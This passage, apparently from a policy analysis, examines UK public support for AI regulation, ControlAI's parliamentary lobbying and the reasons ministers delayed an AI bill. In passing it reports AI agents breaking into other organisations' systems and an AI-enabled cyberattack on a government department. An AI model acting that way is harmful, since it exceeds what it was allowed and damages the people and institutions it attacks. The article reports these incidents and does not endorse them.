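| ControlAI | The law should prohibit the development of smarter-than-human AI | 60% | Measure |
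| Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing institutes | It is important that government or regulators can stop the use of a product that poses a risk of serious harm | 88% | Measure, rated for importance |
| Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing institutes | Laws and regulation would make me more comfortable with AI | 72% | Aim |

YouGov asked the same people about all four proposals, so at least 27% of them (87 − 60) wanted proof of safety but did not support a ban on smarter-than-human AI. The difference between the two policies would depend on the regulator. A strict regulator could refuse every application, while a lenient one might accept a company's test results as proof, which would make the rule little more than mandatory testing.

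The 60% support for a ban also needs careful interpretation, because respondents judged the ban without comparing it with alternatives. When the AI Policy Institute offered American supporters of a ban the option of mandatory standards, most preferred the standards, and many British supporters probably would too.

The institutes had no comparable campaign to promote, but their survey mainly covered specific uses of AI, such as facial recognition in policing and the assessment of loan applications. The 88% figure is therefore better evidence of support for taking a harmful product off the market than for controls on frontier developers. The 72% figure, up from 62% in the previous survey two years earlier, measures what would reassure people, and many different laws might do that.

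These results fit the seven-country experiment by Lundgren and Tallberg, in which Britons were among those who most preferred safety to innovation. But none of these questions included the drawback that ministers now cite. A voter who wants proof of safety might hesitate if requiring it meant that British hospitals and software companies received new models months after their American competitors.

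### ControlAI's campaign in Parliament

ControlAI used its poll in a lobbying campaign. Its staff wrote to parliamentarians one at a time, asked to meet, argued that advanced AI could escape human control, and invited each to sign a short public statement. The statement praised specialised AI for science and medicine, warned that superintelligence would threaten national security, and called on the government to keep its promise of binding rules. A politician could sign it without opposing AI in general or breaking with Labour's manifesto.

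Leticia García Martínez, who gave many of the briefings, wrote that she had met more than 70 parliamentarians by May 2025. About a third were MPs, about a third were members of the Lords, and the rest sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Few knew much about the subject beforehand. The statement had 16 signatures when ControlAI published its poll in February 2025 and more than 100 by December, including that of Des Browne, a former Labour defence secretary.

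That is fast growth for a technical subject, but the signatories are still a small minority, since the Commons alone has 650 members. They also had no way to force a vote. The government controls most of Parliament's timetable, and a bill from a backbencher or a peer rarely becomes law without the government's help. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, twice introduced a bill to create an AI authority, but it didn't become law. Five months after the statement passed 100 names, the government presented a legislative programme with no AI bill.

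Parliament became more demanding later in 2026. *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reports that peers called in September for emergency powers such as an "AI kill switch". The government's amendment to the cyber bill followed in October. ControlAI may have contributed by making more members familiar with the argument. But AI agents had been breaking into other organisations' systems since the summer, and those incidents would have alarmed Parliament even without a campaign.

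### An experiment on legislators' attention

An earlier American experiment gives some idea of what this kind of contact can achieve. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (2023), the political scientists Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with The Future Society, an AI policy think tank, to email more than 7,000 US state legislators before ChatGPT had made AI a familiar subject. They randomly assigned legislators to receive a story about a person affected by AI, expert information, or, as a control, a general message about the think tank. The emails also varied in whether they stressed ethics or economic competition.

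Schiff and Schiff then tracked whether recipients followed the links in the email and signed up for a webinar on AI policy. The stories and the expert information both produced more engagement than the general message, by about the same amount. Because recipients got one of the emails at random, the content of the messages is a good explanation for the difference. ControlAI's campaign had no control group.

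Engagement is weak evidence of how a legislator will vote, though. Clicking a link takes a second, and in many offices an assistant would have done it. A legislator may read about AI in order to oppose regulating it, and party leaders and lobbyists also influence votes when a bill arrives. Signing ControlAI's statement is a stronger commitment because it is public and takes a position. But a Labour MP who signed was endorsing what the party had already promised, which carried very little political risk, much less than rebelling against the government on a bill would.

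### Explanations for the delay

Low salience made the pledge easy to postpone. It took up one sentence of a long manifesto, and the next general election isn't due until 2029. If British voters resemble Americans, who ranked AI near the bottom of their concerns in 2026, few would have changed their vote over a missing bill. But low salience can't explain why ministers still refused to introduce a bill in December 2026. By then the prime minister was warning of a "dangerous tipping point", and the Department for Work and Pensions had suffered a cyberattack that he suspected AI tools had enabled.

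Doubt about the bill's design explains more of the delay in 2025, when a short bill on testing grew into a comprehensive one that also covered copyright. It is a less convincing reason for having no bill at all, since Kyle's original plan was simple and California passed a fairly short law on frontier models in 2025. AISI poses a harder design problem. Companies voluntarily show it unreleased models, and officials fear it could lose that early access if a new regulator is created, Constantin reports, citing The Guardian.

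Growth policy fits the programme of May 2026, which treated AI mainly as something to test and adopt faster. The Commons committee used growth to argue for the opposite policy, reasoning that businesses and the public won't adopt AI they don't trust. Both effects are plausible, but companies bear the cost of a new rule straight away, while any gain in trust would come slowly and be hard to attribute to the law.

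Of the possible reasons for the bill's delay, relations with Washington and the American companies have the most direct evidence. They appear in the reports of the first delay in February 2025 and in Reynolds's explanation almost two years later. In October Narayan told Parliament that ministers had been working with the developers and the US government to "retain access" for AISI to unreleased models, which suggests that ministers did not assume this access would continue.

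The fear that companies would stop releasing models in Britain if it regulated them looks exaggerated. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the European Union, compared with the United States. The difference is four percentage points, although the EU has binding rules for general-purpose models and Britain has none. The delayed or withheld releases could include the most important models, and a company would lose less by leaving Britain because it is a smaller market than the EU. Still, most releases reached the EU on time despite its AI law.

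Britain is therefore only a partly independent test of the American pattern. It shows that a popular measure can stall without a filibuster, a presidential veto or a fight over state laws, because a government that controls the timetable can choose not to introduce the bill. But the British government's reluctance comes partly from its dependence on American companies and on an American administration that opposes strict rules. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons committee, thinks ministers underestimate the strength of their position and argues that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.
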